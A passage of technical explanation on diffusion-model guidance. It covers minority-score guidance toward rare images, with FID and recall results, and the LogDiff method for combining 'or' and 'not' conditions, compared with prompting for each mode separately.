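Um and colleagues first define a measure of rarity that works without labels, which they call the minority score. They add heavy noise to a real image, have the diffusion model predict the clean image in one step, and measure the distance between the prediction and the original. The prediction is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and common images dominate that average. It therefore changes a frontal face little but tends to remove glasses or a hat, which gives faces with those features a higher score.

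They sort the training images into levels by this score and train a classifier to predict the level from a noisy image. Guidance towards a high level then uses the ordinary formula, with the level in place of the class. The table compares their sampler with ordinary sampling from the same kind of diffusion model, using only the most unusual real images as the reference set.

| Dataset | FID, ordinary | FID, guided to rare images | Recall, ordinary | Recall, guided to rare images |
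|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | 75.1 | 27.0 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Bedrooms | 62.8 | 41.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet 256×256 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Brain scans | 21.7 | 19.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

FID improved on every dataset, so the method produces more images like the rare ones. In the brain scans, these include images showing severe brain shrinkage, which researchers may want when real examples are scarce. On bedrooms, recall fell, so the guided images covered fewer kinds of unusual bedroom, although they were closer to unusual bedrooms on average. Guidance towards rarity can evidently lose modes among the rare images too.

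A sampler that produced only rare images would do better on every one of these scores than one that reproduced the true proportions exactly. The user chooses how rare the images should be, so the same classifier can also steer toward common ones. When Um and colleagues chose the most common level and raised the guidance scale, the outputs became more typical. They warn that someone could use the method to suppress minority features.

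The levels could also help restore a realistic mix. If a program draws each level, rare or common, as often as it occurs in the real data and then guides at γ = 1, an accurate classifier and sampler will reproduce the original distribution. Um and colleagues did not test this, and their method also requires training a new classifier, which they describe as demanding for very large datasets.

### Requests that allow alternatives

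Some modes disappear because a program combines two conditions incorrectly. Suppose someone asks for a digit that is red or yellow. A common method adds half of the guidance for "red" to half of the guidance for "yellow". But

½ ∇ log p(red | x) + ½ ∇ log p(yellow | x) = ∇ log √( p(red | x) · p(yellow | x) )

so this favours images that could be both. If the classifier gives a red digit probabilities of 0.98 for red and 0.01 for yellow, the square root is 0.10. For an orange digit with 0.45 for each colour, it is 0.45. Alesiani and colleagues found that this baseline did mix red and yellow into orange, and that its outputs became less varied as they raised the guidance weight from 1 to 2.5.

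Their own method, LogDiff, uses the probability of the whole request. Since a digit can't be both colours, that is the sum p(red | x) + p(yellow | x), which is 0.99 for the red digit and 0.90 for the orange one. Its gradient is

[ p(red | x) · ∇ log p(red | x) + p(yellow | x) · ∇ log p(yellow | x) ] / [ p(red | x) + p(yellow | x) ]

As an image becomes red, the weight on "yellow" decreases. The share of outputs that satisfied requests of this kind rose from 77.0% to 98.0% on coloured digits and from 63.3% to 94.3% on simple three-dimensional shapes. The outputs also stayed varied at high weights.

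Unlike the methods that push outputs apart, this method aims for the right distribution. At γ = 1 and with accurate probabilities, it produces red and yellow in the same ratio as the unguided distribution. If 80% of the digits in these two colours are red, 80% of the outputs should be red. The measured variety is consistent with this, but the coloured digits are a weak test because the unguided model's outputs suggest that all colours were about equally common. At higher weights, the sampler's errors could still shift the ratio.

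The method can also express "A and not B", which Alesiani and colleagues use at each step to separate the intended class from its most plausible rival. The push away from B has weight p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of B, so the weight is 0.67 at p = 0.4 and 0.05 at p = 0.05. Moderate use improved FID on ImageNet and reduced confusion between classes. But the push is strongest on images that resemble the rival, and these may include valid images of the intended class, such as a corgi seen from behind.

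A user who can name the modes in advance can control their shares more simply, by prompting for each one separately. To get 100 corgi images with a quarter from behind, the user can request 25 with that pose and 75 with other poses. If only 90% of the requests for a back view succeed, 28 requests give about 25. This works at any guidance strength, as long as the generator can draw the pose at all. It can't restore modes that nobody thought to name. When Um and colleagues guided a model with CelebA's existing labels for minority features, such as eyeglasses, the FID against the most unusual faces was 51.7. Guidance with the minority score, which needs no list of features, gave 27.0 (lower is better).
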